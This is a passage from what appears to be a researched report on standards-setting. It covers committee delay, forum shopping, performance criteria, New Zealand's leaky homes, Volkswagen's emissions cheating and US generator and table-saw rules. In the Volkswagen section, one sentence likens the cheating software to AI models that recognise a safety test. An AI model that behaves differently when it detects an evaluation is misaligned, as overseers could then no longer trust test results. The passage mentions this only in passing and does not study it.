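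Simcoe tested the model on 2,601 IETF drafts that 249 working groups produced from 1993 to 2003, as the internet turned from an academic network into a business. He measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared how delay grew with that share for 773 standards and for 393 unendorsed documents. Because both kinds go through the same process, a slow chairman or a difficult technology should delay them equally, and any extra delay for the standards should reflect conflict over who wins.

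Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he corrected for drafts that switch from one track to the other. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade, because a university can't offer a technology company a patent licence or support in some other committee. This result is weaker, because the delay shrinks to three months and is not statistically significant when he compares proposals within working groups.

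These estimates measure time and don't show that commercial conflict weakened any standard. In the model, holding out can raise quality because members reject mediocre designs, unless the concessions are bad technical compromises. But the archive does show that a draft can lose its status as a standard. IETF participants told Simcoe that a draft intended as a standard sometimes ends up as an unendorsed document, and that the reverse doesn't happen. One protocol for looking up the names of devices on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as information only. The wording of its requirements may not have changed, but nobody had to comply with them any more.

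### Exit, and the case for a weaker standard

Firms can also exit, so a committee that wants to reduce harm has to consider how many firms will adopt a standard as well as what the standard requires.

Let s be the stringency of a standard, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a firm that adopts it cuts the harm it causes by the fraction s. Suppose also that the share of firms adopting is 1 − s, so adoption falls from all firms at s = 0 to none at s = 1. If all firms cause equal harm, the standard removes a share s(1 − s) of the total. This share is largest at s = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2s, is zero and the standard removes 25 percent of all harm. At s = 0.8 the standard removes only 16 percent, because only a fifth of firms adopt it. A committee would therefore remove more harm by weakening its draft from 0.8 to 0.5, but if it continued to 0.2, the reduction would fall back to 16 percent, the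 same as at 0.8.

This argument fails if a law compels adoption. When every firm must comply, the standard removes a share s of the harm, so the strictest version is best, ignoring compliance costs. If the law binds only a quarter of firms and the rest choose as before, the best stringency rises to two thirds. If it binds half or more, the strictest version is best.

The argument also changes if a few firms cause most of the harm. Suppose that a tenth of firms cause 90 percent of it and refuse to adopt any standard. The best standard is still s = 0.5, but it now removes only 2.5 percent of the harm, so stringency hardly matters. Suppose instead that the same firms would accept a standard of 0.2 but nothing stricter. Then that weak standard is the best one by a wide margin.

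| Assumption | Best stringency | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption falls steadily as stringency rises | 0.5 | 25% |
| A law binds a quarter of firms | 0.67 | 33% |
| A law binds every firm | 1 | 100% |
| A tenth of firms cause 90% of harm and never adopt | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| The same tenth adopt if stringency is 0.2 or less | 0.2 | 19.6% |

All of these figures depend on how adoption responds to stringency, and committees seldom know that. The firms that threaten to leave know more about it than anyone else, but they have a reason to exaggerate. The first firms to adopt a standard are also likely to be those that already nearly meet it, in which case counting adopters overstates the standard's effect. A committee that accepts the case for a weaker draft should at least ask which firms the change would bring in and how much harm those firms cause.

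The prospect of legal force also makes a strict standard harder to agree on, even though it makes the standard more useful. A firm can ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes, but if it expects a law to make the standard compulsory, it has a reason to fight any clause it objects to.

### Friendlier standards bodies

A firm that leaves one committee can take its proposal to another. Simcoe (2014) points out in *Governing the Anticommons* that economists have modelled standards bodies both as places to bargain and as certifiers. The second view explains why firms don't always pick the most lenient body.

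*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a three-stage game. First, a sponsor chooses a certifier. The certifier then examines the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, possibly after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve a proposal, but its approval persuades more users.

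Suppose, as an invented example, that buyers value a product at −2 plus a hidden quality that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. A strict body approves the product only if the total is at least 0. Half of such products pass, and an approved one is worth 1 to buyers on average. A lenient body, which also cares about the firm's profit, approves totals as low as −1.5. Seven out of eight products then pass, and buyers still expect a gain of 0.25, so the firm does better with the lenient body. But if the product starts at −3, buyers expect a loss of 0.25 when the lenient body approves it, so they ignore the endorsement. The firm then has to improve its offer or go to the strict body, where it has a one-in-four chance of approval.

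Lerner and Tirole conclude that sponsors of more attractive proposals choose friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this on 59 bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with a point each for being a special interest group, admitting only corporations, deciding by majority vote and being founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body required, such as free patent licences or binding dispute resolution. Friendlier bodies required fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. The correlation was stronger in fields where sponsors had many bodies to choose from, as the theory implies.

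The scores are crude, as the economists acknowledge, and the data cover only the rules in force in October 2002 and don't follow any firm from one body to another. They do show that firms can choose between bodies with different procedures. Of the bodies, 34 percent approved standards by majority, 27 percent by supermajority and 13 percent by consensus, with no information on the rest.

The theory implies that a sponsor can lead a committee to either weaken or strengthen a draft. A sponsor with a popular product can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, and the committee may soften the text to keep it, while a sponsor with a doubtful product needs the committee's good name and may accept tougher terms. This willingness depends on buyers caring about what the certifier checks. If the harm falls on other people, as with pollution, buyers have less reason to distrust a lenient endorsement, and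 firms have less reason to seek a strict one.

### Who can afford to stay

Every model of delay assumes that waiting is a burden, and the burden is greater for some members than for others. In December 2010 NIST asked for views on federal participation in standards work. Its summary of the 92 responses lists the usual complaints that development takes too long, that taking part costs too much, and that agencies need more money for travel and membership dues. Standards bodies sent 34 of the responses, industry sent 21, and non-profits sent 15. The non-profits were trade associations, professional societies and educational institutions, and the summary has no separate category for consumer or environmental groups. Groups that can't afford to attend committees may not have the staff to answer such requests either.

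Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe consensus without side payments as a war of attrition, in which each sponsor holds out for its own proposal until all but one give up. If only the sponsors know how good their own proposals are, delay can be useful, because those with the best proposals have the most reason to hold out. Even so, Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice is sometimes better. Waiting is harder to justify if sponsors differ in wealth, since a rich sponsor can outlast a poor one with a better proposal.

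ISO 26000 provides the clearest data on who took part in drafting and how successful they were. A 2007 list of 364 experts and observers contained 91 people from industry, 67 from government, 63 from non-governmental organisations, 41 from consumer bodies, 25 from labour, and 77 from research, consultancy and similar services. Industry made up a quarter of the list but submitted 683 comments on the draft that Balzarova and Castka studied, about 40 percent of the comments from individual groups. That is 7.5 comments per industry participant, compared with 4.2 for non-governmental organisations and 3.6 for labour.

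Drafters accepted similar shares of each group's comments for the next draft: 27 percent of industry's, 25 percent of non-governmental organisations', 28 percent of labour's and 30 percent of consumers'. Balzarova and Castka found no significant difference between these rates, and concluded that industry had the most influence because it commented the most.

That conclusion depends on giving every comment equal weight, and the results of the substantive disputes were more mixed. Industry opposed a section on how organisations govern themselves and lost. Its members also wanted the standard to state that it had no relation to legal compliance, but the next draft made respect for the rule of law a fundamental principle. Consumer representatives wanted certification by independent bodies. Industry opposed this, and the committee mostly rejected the consumer representatives' comments. That issue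 may have mattered more than all the others, because a company can claim to follow a guidance standard without anybody checking.

### Who knows first, and who knows most

ISO had already rejected the certification that consumers wanted before the drafting committee existed. During preparatory work between 2002 and 2004, ISO found that stakeholders were divided on certification, and it dropped the idea so that all of them would take part. Comments that reopened this or any other settled point about the standard's format mostly failed. A comparison of the working drafts alone would show little trace of the decision.

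Early information is central to Büthe and Mattli's explanation, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), of who wins in international standard-setting. They studied ISO, its electrical counterpart the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the International Accounting Standards Board, using over 200 interviews and surveys of more than 2,000 firms. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary in The Regulatory Review, reports that a country's firms gain influence if they hear about an international project early and then speak with a single voice. Both depend on how well the country's domestic standards organisations work. European institutions work well for products and American ones for finance, so European interests tend to prevail in product standards and American interests in accounting rules.

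This explains which firms shape a standard better than it explains whether the standard gets stricter or weaker. The evidence is mostly what firms and interviewees reported, and the main comparison covers only two regions and two fields, which also differ in other ways. But the explanation does fit what happened to certification in ISO 26000, where people who joined for the drafting could no longer change the most important decision.

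A member with a monopoly on technical knowledge may not need votes to shape a standard. *Standardization as Spaces of Diversity* (Loconto and Demortain, 2017) describes how the Rainforest Alliance, a certification organisation, extended its farm standard to tea. In 2007 and 2008 a small group of its experts met regularly with specialists from Unilever, which owned large plantations in Kenya. Unilever held a monopoly on knowledge about conventional tea production, and it wanted to sell its tea as sustainable. The group wrote the standard quickly and without competition from other parties. Unilever's Kenyan estates applied for certification in 2008 and passed with more than 80 percent compliance.

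The standard was not very stringent for those estates, although they did have to change how they handled waste and biodiversity. Kenyan tea growers already used no pesticides and few herbicides, which is one reason the experts chose to work there. The same criteria might have been demanding in India, so the result doesn't prove that Unilever shaped the text in its own favor. But without a second source of expertise, the Rainforest Alliance would have found it hard to judge whether a criterion was sensible or just convenient.

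Firms also have honest reasons to withhold information. Firms told Chiao and colleagues in interviews that even identifying which of their published patents were relevant to a standard would reveal their plans to rivals. Sharing safety data would probably do the same, and disclosing a fault could also lead to a lawsuit.

### Pressure from government

Büthe and Mattli found that states play little part in private international rule-making, despite the large sums at stake. The figures for ISO 26000 are consistent with this finding. Government participants had 23 percent of their comments accepted, the lowest rate of any single group, though the gap is small. A government official on a committee is one of many participants and often has no product to offer.

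Governments have more power outside the committee than in it, as the letters from US officials about LEO-4000's first draft showed. They can also decide who may attend. The American telecommunications trade association, TIA, complains in *International Standards & Specification Setting* that export restrictions have hindered American companies' work in standards bodies since May 2019. A credible threat of regulation can also strengthen a draft, since firms may prefer a strict standard they wrote themselves to a law written by someone else.

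### Public records and private bargains

When a committee publishes its drafts, minutes and comment files, outsiders can see a change while there is still time to object. Researchers also depend on these records to study committees. Balzarova and Castka could study the drafting of ISO 26000 only because ISO published the comments on it, which it had not done for earlier standards. Büthe and Mattli relied on surveys instead, because private international bodies have to keep so few records.

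Openness may also make compromise harder. A delegate who has publicly called a clause essential will look weak, or disloyal to the people who sent her, if she trades it away the next day. In Simcoe's model, delays are longer when delegates lose more by conceding. The IETF, which does much of its work on public mailing lists, slowed considerably as commercial interest grew. But Simcoe had no secretive committee to compare it with, so his results don't show whether openness made the delays longer or shorter.

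There is better evidence that public files miss much of the bargaining. Only 3 percent of the comments on ISO 26000 sought consensus, either by asking for more discussion or by complaining of exclusion. Balzarova and Castka explain that participants looked for agreement elsewhere, in plenary sessions, informal conversations and email lists, and seem to have protested in written comments only as a last resort. Delegates would have talked privately anyway, so this doesn't show that publication drove the bargaining into private. Simcoe notes that standards bodies are also often reluctant to allow open bargaining because they fear antitrust suits.

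A standards developer can limit the damage by publishing each draft, each comment and the reason for accepting or rejecting it, while letting members talk freely between drafts. Outsiders could then see what changed and the committee's stated reasons, but not what anyone had offered in exchange.

### Do consensus rules prevent domination?

TIA argues that established procedures keep any one country or company from having an outsized influence, and that open rules let participants spot and stop coordinated voting. As an example, it cites the IETF, where the committee that nominates leaders may include no more than two people from the same organisation.

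The evidence supports this claim fairly well for single companies. IETF working groups argue for longer as more companies join, which they would have no reason to do if one firm could impose its technology. Simcoe expects a committee with one much stronger member to settle quickly. In ISO 26000, industry's comments were no more successful than anyone else's. Unilever did dominate the work on tea, but that work was done by a small group of experts, not a committee with balanced seats and a right to object, so the case supports TIA's rules.

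The rules do less to limit the influence of a whole industry with a common interest. They don't limit how many comments its members can write, pay for anyone else to attend, or supply independent technical facts. TIA seems to accept that participation needs funding, since it asks the government for tax incentives or grants to support it, although it aims to strengthen American leadership.

TIA and Simcoe both draw mainly on standards that make products work together, where rival companies each have a reason to stop the others from winning. When a committee decides how much safety to require, the same companies may all prefer the cheaper requirement. If so, they have no reason to check one another, and any resistance has to come from other members, who are usually fewer and have less money.

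## What is gained and lost when a standard measures results instead of naming methods?

A committee that can't agree on which methods to allow can often still agree to measure results, as the LEO-4000 committee did in May 2009. Governments encourage that choice, with good reason. But a performance criterion has more parts than a design criterion, and changing any of them can affect how strict the standard is.

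### The official preference and the reasons for it

The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised* tells US agencies to prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate". Where standards mix performance and design requirements, it tells agencies to select those that leave the most flexibility. This preference is only one of a dozen factors that agencies should consider when choosing standards, and it doesn't bind the committees that write them.

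Trade rules contain the same preference. Article 2.8 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member countries to base technical regulations on performance "rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. Technical regulations are mandatory, but Annex 3, a code of good practice for standards bodies, applies the same preference to voluntary standards. An agreement from the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which predates the WTO, covered both regulations and standards in a single clause.

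A design rule can restrict trade because it often describes whatever domestic firms already make. If a country requires hard hats to have polyethylene shells, a foreign firm can't sell fibreglass ones there, even if they protect the wearer better. A falling-weight test lets makers of both kinds compete and doesn't favour polyethylene suppliers. It also allows materials that nobody had thought of when the committee wrote the standard.

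Firms can also look for the cheapest way to comply, according to *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and researchers. But the search itself costs money, and some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do. Trade associations and governments write optional codes of practice for such firms, but firms and inspectors sometimes treat the codes as binding, which makes them prescriptive rules in practice.

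There is little evidence on whether performance standards work better overall. Coglianese and Nash found no systematic study comparing them with other kinds of rules, despite asking the workshop's participants, searching the academic literature and sending a request to an international mailing list. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still called the case for performance standards largely theoretical. Most of this literature is about government regulation, where inspectors can impose penalties. Voluntary standards usually have weaker enforcement, so any problems with checking results are probably worse.

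### The parts of a performance criterion

A performance criterion has at least six parts:

- the outcome it is meant to secure, such as protecting a worker's head;
- the metric, such as the force that reaches the head;
- the test method, such as dropping a weight onto the helmet;
- the threshold that separates a pass from a fail;
- the sampling rule, which determines how many helmets to test and how many may fail;
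- the verifier, who does the testing or checks the results.

Suppose a standard's main requirement is "The helmet shall protect the wearer from a falling brick." To test a model, an independent laboratory drops a weight onto the crown of each of ten helmets and measures the peak force that reaches the head. The model passes if none of the ten transmits more than 4,000 newtons. If one in ten helmets of this model would exceed that limit, the model still has about a 35 percent chance of passing (0.9¹⁰).

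The table changes one part at a time and keeps the helmet and the headline requirement the same. All the failure rates are invented.

| Part changed | New version | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | As described above | 35% |
| Outcome | Protection from side blows too; three helmets in ten fail at least one test | 3% |
| Metric | Average force across the ten helmets, typically 3,600 newtons | Nearly 100% |
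| Test method | The laboratory chills the helmets first; two in ten fail | 11% |
| Threshold | 4,300 newtons, which one helmet in a hundred exceeds | 90% |
| Sampling rule | One of the ten helmets may fail | 74% |
| Verifier | The manufacturer tests up to three sets of ten and reports only the best | 72% |

A committee member can therefore weaken the standard without changing the 4,000-newton limit. The model's chance of passing more than doubles if the standard allows one failure in ten, and few outsiders would notice the change. Letting manufacturers do their own testing has almost the same effect if nobody requires them to report failed attempts. To see whether a standard got weaker between two drafts, a reader has to compare the test annexes as well as the limits.

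Circular A-119 may lead agencies to overlook such changes. It advises them that standards for methods of measurement or testing will "ordinarily warrant less scrutiny" if they are mainly empirical. This makes sense for calibrating a thermometer, but choosing whether to chill a helmet before testing it partly means choosing whether the standard should protect people who work outdoors in winter.

### When performance criteria work

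Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that performance-based rules can work poorly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Such a rule needs an outcome that someone can measure, a measure that tracks the harm the rule is supposed to prevent, and someone to check the results.

Measurement is easiest when the harm is frequent and visible. A device in a factory's smokestack can record emissions continuously, so a regulator can see whether the factory meets its limit. Nuclear meltdowns and serious fires are too rare to measure this way, so engineers have to predict how a plant or building would perform, and their predictions depend on assumptions. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes an American fire code that evaluates buildings against eight fire scenarios. Whether people survive also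 depends on how they behave when the alarm sounds, which is hard to model.

One participant in the 2002 workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model too favourably. The firm may sincerely believe the result, so a check for fraud wouldn't catch the error. Coglianese and Nash suggest that design standards may be better when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. However, some participants called such prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" because nobody may know how much safety they provide. An inspector can easily check the spacing of sprinklers, but that doesn't show how many people would survive a fire. Poor measurement is a problem for both kinds of rule, but a performance standard at least makes it harder to ignore.

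When regulators can't set a meaningful limit, they may require a procedure instead. The American meat inspection system introduced in 1997 used both approaches. As May explains, there was enough research on Salmonella to set enforceable limits, which are a performance criterion, and government inspectors take samples to check them. There was no comparable basis for E. coli limits, so plants do their own tests and inspectors mainly check that the testing takes place, which is closer to a process criterion.

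The wider system also requires each plant to identify its hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call rules of this kind "management-based regulation" in their paper of that name. The plans don't guarantee safe meat. A ConAgra ground beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, but inspectors failed to act. The company then recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

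The second condition, that the measure must track the harm, can fail even if every measurement is accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The original American standard tested only whether children could open them. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the bottles either, and those who could often left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, the first performance test for air bags used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, regulators eventually added tests for the neglected group.

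A criterion closer to the final goal would avoid some of these mistakes. A limit on child poisonings, for instance, would have included poisonings from bottles that adults left open. But poisonings also depend on what parents do, and collecting enough cases to judge one manufacturer's bottle would take years. A committee often has to choose between a measure that is easy to verify and one that is closer to its goal.

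### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reform shows what can happen when nobody can check the results. The Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive rules with a performance-based code, which took effect on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the reform followed more than a decade of discussion and was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders could propose an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents showed that it met the code. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings.

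From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand, especially in the big cities. These houses had no eaves, and their walls had a continuous outer layer of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene over a timber frame. The walls often had no cavity behind this layer to drain water, and from 1995 many builders used untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into cracks and joints. The trapped water rotted the frames.

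May's summary of the official inquiries shows that several parts of the performance system failed at once. The code had no objective for providing shelter and lacked detail on keeping out moisture, so the outcome was poorly specified. There were no approved methods for weathertightness. Councils and private certifiers couldn't judge how well the new cladding would perform, and the Act didn't require anyone to inspect a building during construction. Developers could build where the council was lenient or hire a private certifier instead, which May thinks led to a race to the bottom in approval standards.

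The most thorough estimate Layton found of the damage came from the accounting firm PwC in 2009. PwC estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 were affected, with a consensus forecast of 42,000. Repairs and related costs for those 42,000 would total NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reported that an expert panel thought 89,000 homes would fail, at a cost of almost NZ$23 billion, but government officials thought this number of homes was probably too high.

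Layton argues that even NZ$11.3 billion is much more than the reform cost the country. Converting the sum to 1991 prices halves it, and discounting future repairs by 8 percent a year brings it down to NZ$1.9 billion. He then subtracts allowances for taxes and for leaks that would have happened under the old rules, adds one for buildings other than homes, and arrives at about NZ$1.4 billion. By his calculation, the reform would have paid for itself if it raised the productivity of building work from 1993 to 2005 by more than about 1.8 percent.

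However, Layton seems to compare discounted repair costs with undiscounted building work. If both are discounted and the work was spread evenly over those years, the required gain rises to about 3.5 percent. His calculation also leaves out the health effects of mould and stress. The reform may still have been worthwhile, but he had no measurement of the productivity gains to show whether it was.

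It is also unclear how much performance criteria were to blame. May points out that similar cladding caused leaks under more prescriptive rules in Vancouver and parts of the United States. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada updated its code requirements. He thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis. The inquiries criticized how New Zealand had applied the performance-based approach but supported keeping it.

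### Volkswagen's emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had far more technical expertise than New Zealand's building certifiers, but Volkswagen evaded the agency's limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The limits were ordinary performance criteria. A car had to emit less than a certain amount per mile in a laboratory test, and the manufacturer could choose how to meet the limit.

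In such a test the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, while the steering wheel hardly moves. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs like these to detect a test, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

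The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the emissions test was so predictable that the cars' software could distinguish it from normal driving, much as some AI models can recognise a safety test. Researchers discovered the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. A less predictable test could have made the same emission limit much harder to evade.

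Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, treated the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about performance standards in general. His later essay argues that firms can exploit the flexibility of these standards to evade them, but he also acknowledges that fraud can occur under any type of rule. If the EPA had required every car to have a particular catalyst, Volkswagen's software could have switched that off too. American law already banned devices that defeat emission controls, but the ban didn't help until someone measured emissions on the road.

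### Technology neutrality and weakness

A technology-neutral criterion can reduce harm by more or less than a ban on one technology, depending on its threshold, though people who want the ban often see the criterion as a retreat. Suppose farms in a region use two insecticides, and the first causes 40 percent of the harm to bees and the second 60 percent. Banning the first would reduce the harm by at most 40 percent, and by less if farmers used more of the second. A neutral limit set at a third of each farm's present harm would reduce the total by 67 percent, but a limit that let every farm continue as before would not reduce it at all.

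A firm can also use neutral wording to shut out its rivals. Coglianese and Nash note that regulators sometimes write performance specifications that only one machine design can meet, and a firm could lobby for a specification that fits its own product.

A standard that measures results isn't neutral when people object to the technology itself. Someone who thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages won't be satisfied with a limit on how many hens may die, however strict. A committee that adopts such a limit has decided that cages are acceptable if the results are good enough. Choosing to measure results therefore couldn't by itself settle the dispute over genetically modified crops in LEO-4000.

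Others object because they think nobody can measure the technology's risks yet. To set a sensible threshold, a committee needs to know how much harm a given exposure causes, and Coglianese and Nash's participants noted that this is sometimes poorly understood. If a chemical might cause disease after 20 years, a one-year test can't rule that out, but a neutral criterion based on that test would still allow the chemical. A committee therefore has to decide whether it would rather risk allowing a harmful chemical or banning a harmless one.

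People with this second objection may accept a compromise that puts the burden of proof on the firm. Coglianese considers who bears that burden one of the important differences between performance-based rules. A standard can require a familiar technology by default and add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use something else if it demonstrates comparable performance. Firms then can't use a new technology until there is good evidence about its risks. But the compromise only works if the people who judge the evidence are competent. New Zealand's "alternative solutions" were based on much the same idea, and its certifiers approved walls that they didn't know how to assess.

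## Do standards in other fields follow the same course?

LEO-4000 started as a certifier's demanding draft and became a scoring system that few farms seem to use. Standards in other fields don't reliably follow that course. Some contained no requirement on the main hazard until a regulator or legislature pressed for one, and then became stricter.

Household products in the United States are a useful comparison because their regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), has to judge voluntary standards in public. If industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard that addresses a hazard, the CPSC can issue its own rule only if it finds that the standard probably won't reduce the risk adequately or that substantial compliance is unlikely. Its findings therefore include estimates of how well the standard works and how many products meet it. The public record on LEO-4000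 doesn't include such estimates.

This legal test also gives manufacturers a reason to write a standard as soon as the commission proposes a rule. Their standard can be weaker than the proposed rule and still block it, if the standard reduces the risk enough and most firms comply.

### Carbon monoxide from portable generators

People sometimes run portable generators in a garage or basement during power cuts, and the exhaust can kill them because a generator emits carbon monoxide at hundreds of times the rate of a petrol car. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) reports at least 1,332 such deaths in the United States from 2004 to 2021.

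Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a developer of product safety standards, convened a committee in 2002 to write a generator standard, UL 2201. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began considering a rule in 2006 and paid the University of Alabama to demonstrate a low-emission prototype. In 2016, neither UL 2201 nor the manufacturers' own standard yet had its current carbon monoxide requirements. That November, the commission proposed limits that would have cut emissions by about 75 percent for the smallest generators and 90 percent for the larger ones. Within 17 months, both standards had carbon monoxide requirements.

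Manufacturers responded to the 2016 proposal with a cheaper alternative, a switch that turns the generator off when carbon monoxide builds up, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. plans new safety rules to crack down on carbon monoxide poisoning* (2022). The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) added the switch to its G300 standard. UL's committee required both a switch and low emissions.

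| | UL 2201 (January 2018) | PGMA G300 (April 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shut-off, ten-minute average | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off, single reading | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Where the tester measures | One foot above the generator's centre | One to two inches above its top |
| Deaths averted in simulations | 99.99% | 86.6% |
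| Estimated share of generators complying, 2022 | 5% | 30% |

ANSI approved both standards, and people with varied interests voted on each, so the consensus rules produced two quite different levels of protection against the same hazard within four months.

The shut-off limits are hard to compare directly because testers measure in different places. CPSC and NIST therefore simulated 511 deaths that occurred in or around homes between 2004 and 2012. They ran about 140,000 simulations with 37 model houses and three detached garages, varying the weather and the generator's size and position. If the generators had complied with UL 2201, practically everyone would have survived, and three people would have needed hospital treatment. With G300, 69 people would still have died and 54 would have gone to hospital.

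A switch stops the engine but can't remove the gas already in the house. Carbon monoxide in a person's blood also keeps rising for a time after the engine stops, and in most of NIST's tests in a real house it would have peaked hours later. A low-emission engine produces less gas. A switch may not trigger if the generator is outdoors near a window, because the gas can drift inside without building up around the sensor. Generators running outdoors accounted for 6 percent of recorded deaths but only 2 percent of simulated ones, so the estimate for G300 may be slightly too high.

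PGMA's estimates are higher still. In a 2023 statement on Business Wire, it cited an analysis by the consultancy Exponent that found generators complying with G300 prevent over 98 percent of deaths from misuse. An announcement in Walls & Ceilings (2024) gave 99 percent, but only for generators running indoors where the gas accumulates around the machine. By March 2026 that condition had disappeared. Lift & Access' *PGMA Highlights CO Safety for Portable Generators* (2026) reported PGMA as saying that the sensor requirements "are credited with a 99% reduction in fatalities". That figure can only describe what compliant generators would do in certain accidents, because actual deaths didn't fall nearly that much. They averaged 85 a year from 2017 to 2019, and CPSC had recorded 103 for 2020 by mid-2022.

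CPSC had its own reason to find G300 inadequate, since that finding would help justify a rule. But it published its simulation plan for comment in 2019 and adjusted it in response, so outsiders could challenge its method.

The uptake figures are also in dispute. PGMA told the commission that over 68 percent of the generators its members shipped met the G300 shut-off requirement by the end of 2022. CPSC's staff estimated 30 percent for the whole market, including non-members.

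By the staff's figures, the weaker standard, G300, prevents more deaths. If G300 averts 87 percent of deaths from the generators that meet it, and 30 percent of generators do, it averts about 26 percent of all generator deaths. UL 2201 averts nearly all deaths from the generators that meet it, but only 5 percent do, so it averts about 5 percent of the total. These estimates assume that each standard covers the same share of generators in homes as of those on sale, and that owners of both kinds are equally careful. If every generator met G300, UL 2201 would have to cover 87 percent of the market to prevent as many deaths. A committee faces this trade-off between stringency and adoption when firms can exit.

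A regulator can avoid that trade-off by making the stricter standard compulsory. In April 2023 CPSC proposed a rule that combined UL's emission limit with an automatic shut-off. It estimated that the rule would prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years and bring more than $7 in benefits for every dollar of direct cost. It also expected the rule to save more people than its 2016 version. CPSC's demand became stricter after industry had responded, partly because the two voluntary standards had shown what manufacturers could build.

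In its *CR comments to the CPSC on the proposed safety standard*, the non-profit Consumer Reports urged the commission to finish the rule quickly. PGMA objected that the rule would raise prices and cause more fires and burns. PGMA was also revising G300, and ANSI approved the new edition, with lower shut-off thresholds, in December 2023. Honda reprogrammed its sensors to meet the new edition, so that a single reading of 600 parts per million stops the engine, according to OPE+'s *Honda generator CO safety system* (2025). The 2018 edition had allowed 800. Honda's ten-minute limit stayed at 400.

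The revision shows how loosely a standards developer can define an interest category. ANSI (2023) published PGMA's call for committee members in the "user" category, which can include distributors and retailers as well as consumers, so a chain store that sells generators could take a user seat.

The rule is still unfinished, as far as the public record shows. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists it at the final stage, but says staff are assessing whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards. It also says they planned to send the commission a notice releasing more data in May 2026. One alternative it lists would let manufacturers comply with either UL 2201 or the 2023 edition of G300, so firms could avoid the emission limit by choosing G300. In its advice for the 2026 hurricane season, CPSC (2026) told buyers to look for either certification and noted that UL 2201 models also have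 reduced emissions.

All of these estimates depend on the switch working, because the simulations covered only generators that comply. In April 2022, CPSC staff wrote a letter about a fatal incident involving a generator certified to G300. *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator* (O'Neill, November 2026) reported that the shut-off had failed on a model made by A-iPower. These two cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

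### Table saws

The saw case began with a device that already worked. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that in 1999 the founders of SawStop invented a system that detects contact with flesh and stops the blade. CPSC started work on a rule in October 2011 and proposed one in May 2017. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe standing in for a finger when the probe approached the spinning blade at one metre per second. The probe travels that far in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so the saw would have to react almost instantly.

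This was a performance criterion that didn't prescribe a technology. A saw could meet it by stopping the blade, dropping it below the table or using a method not yet invented. But the trade press called it a requirement for "SawStop-style" devices, and SawStop's competitors could reasonably worry that they would have to license its technology or design around it. Consumer Reports points out that disputes over voluntary standards arise when the agreed text unfairly favours one technology or manufacturer.

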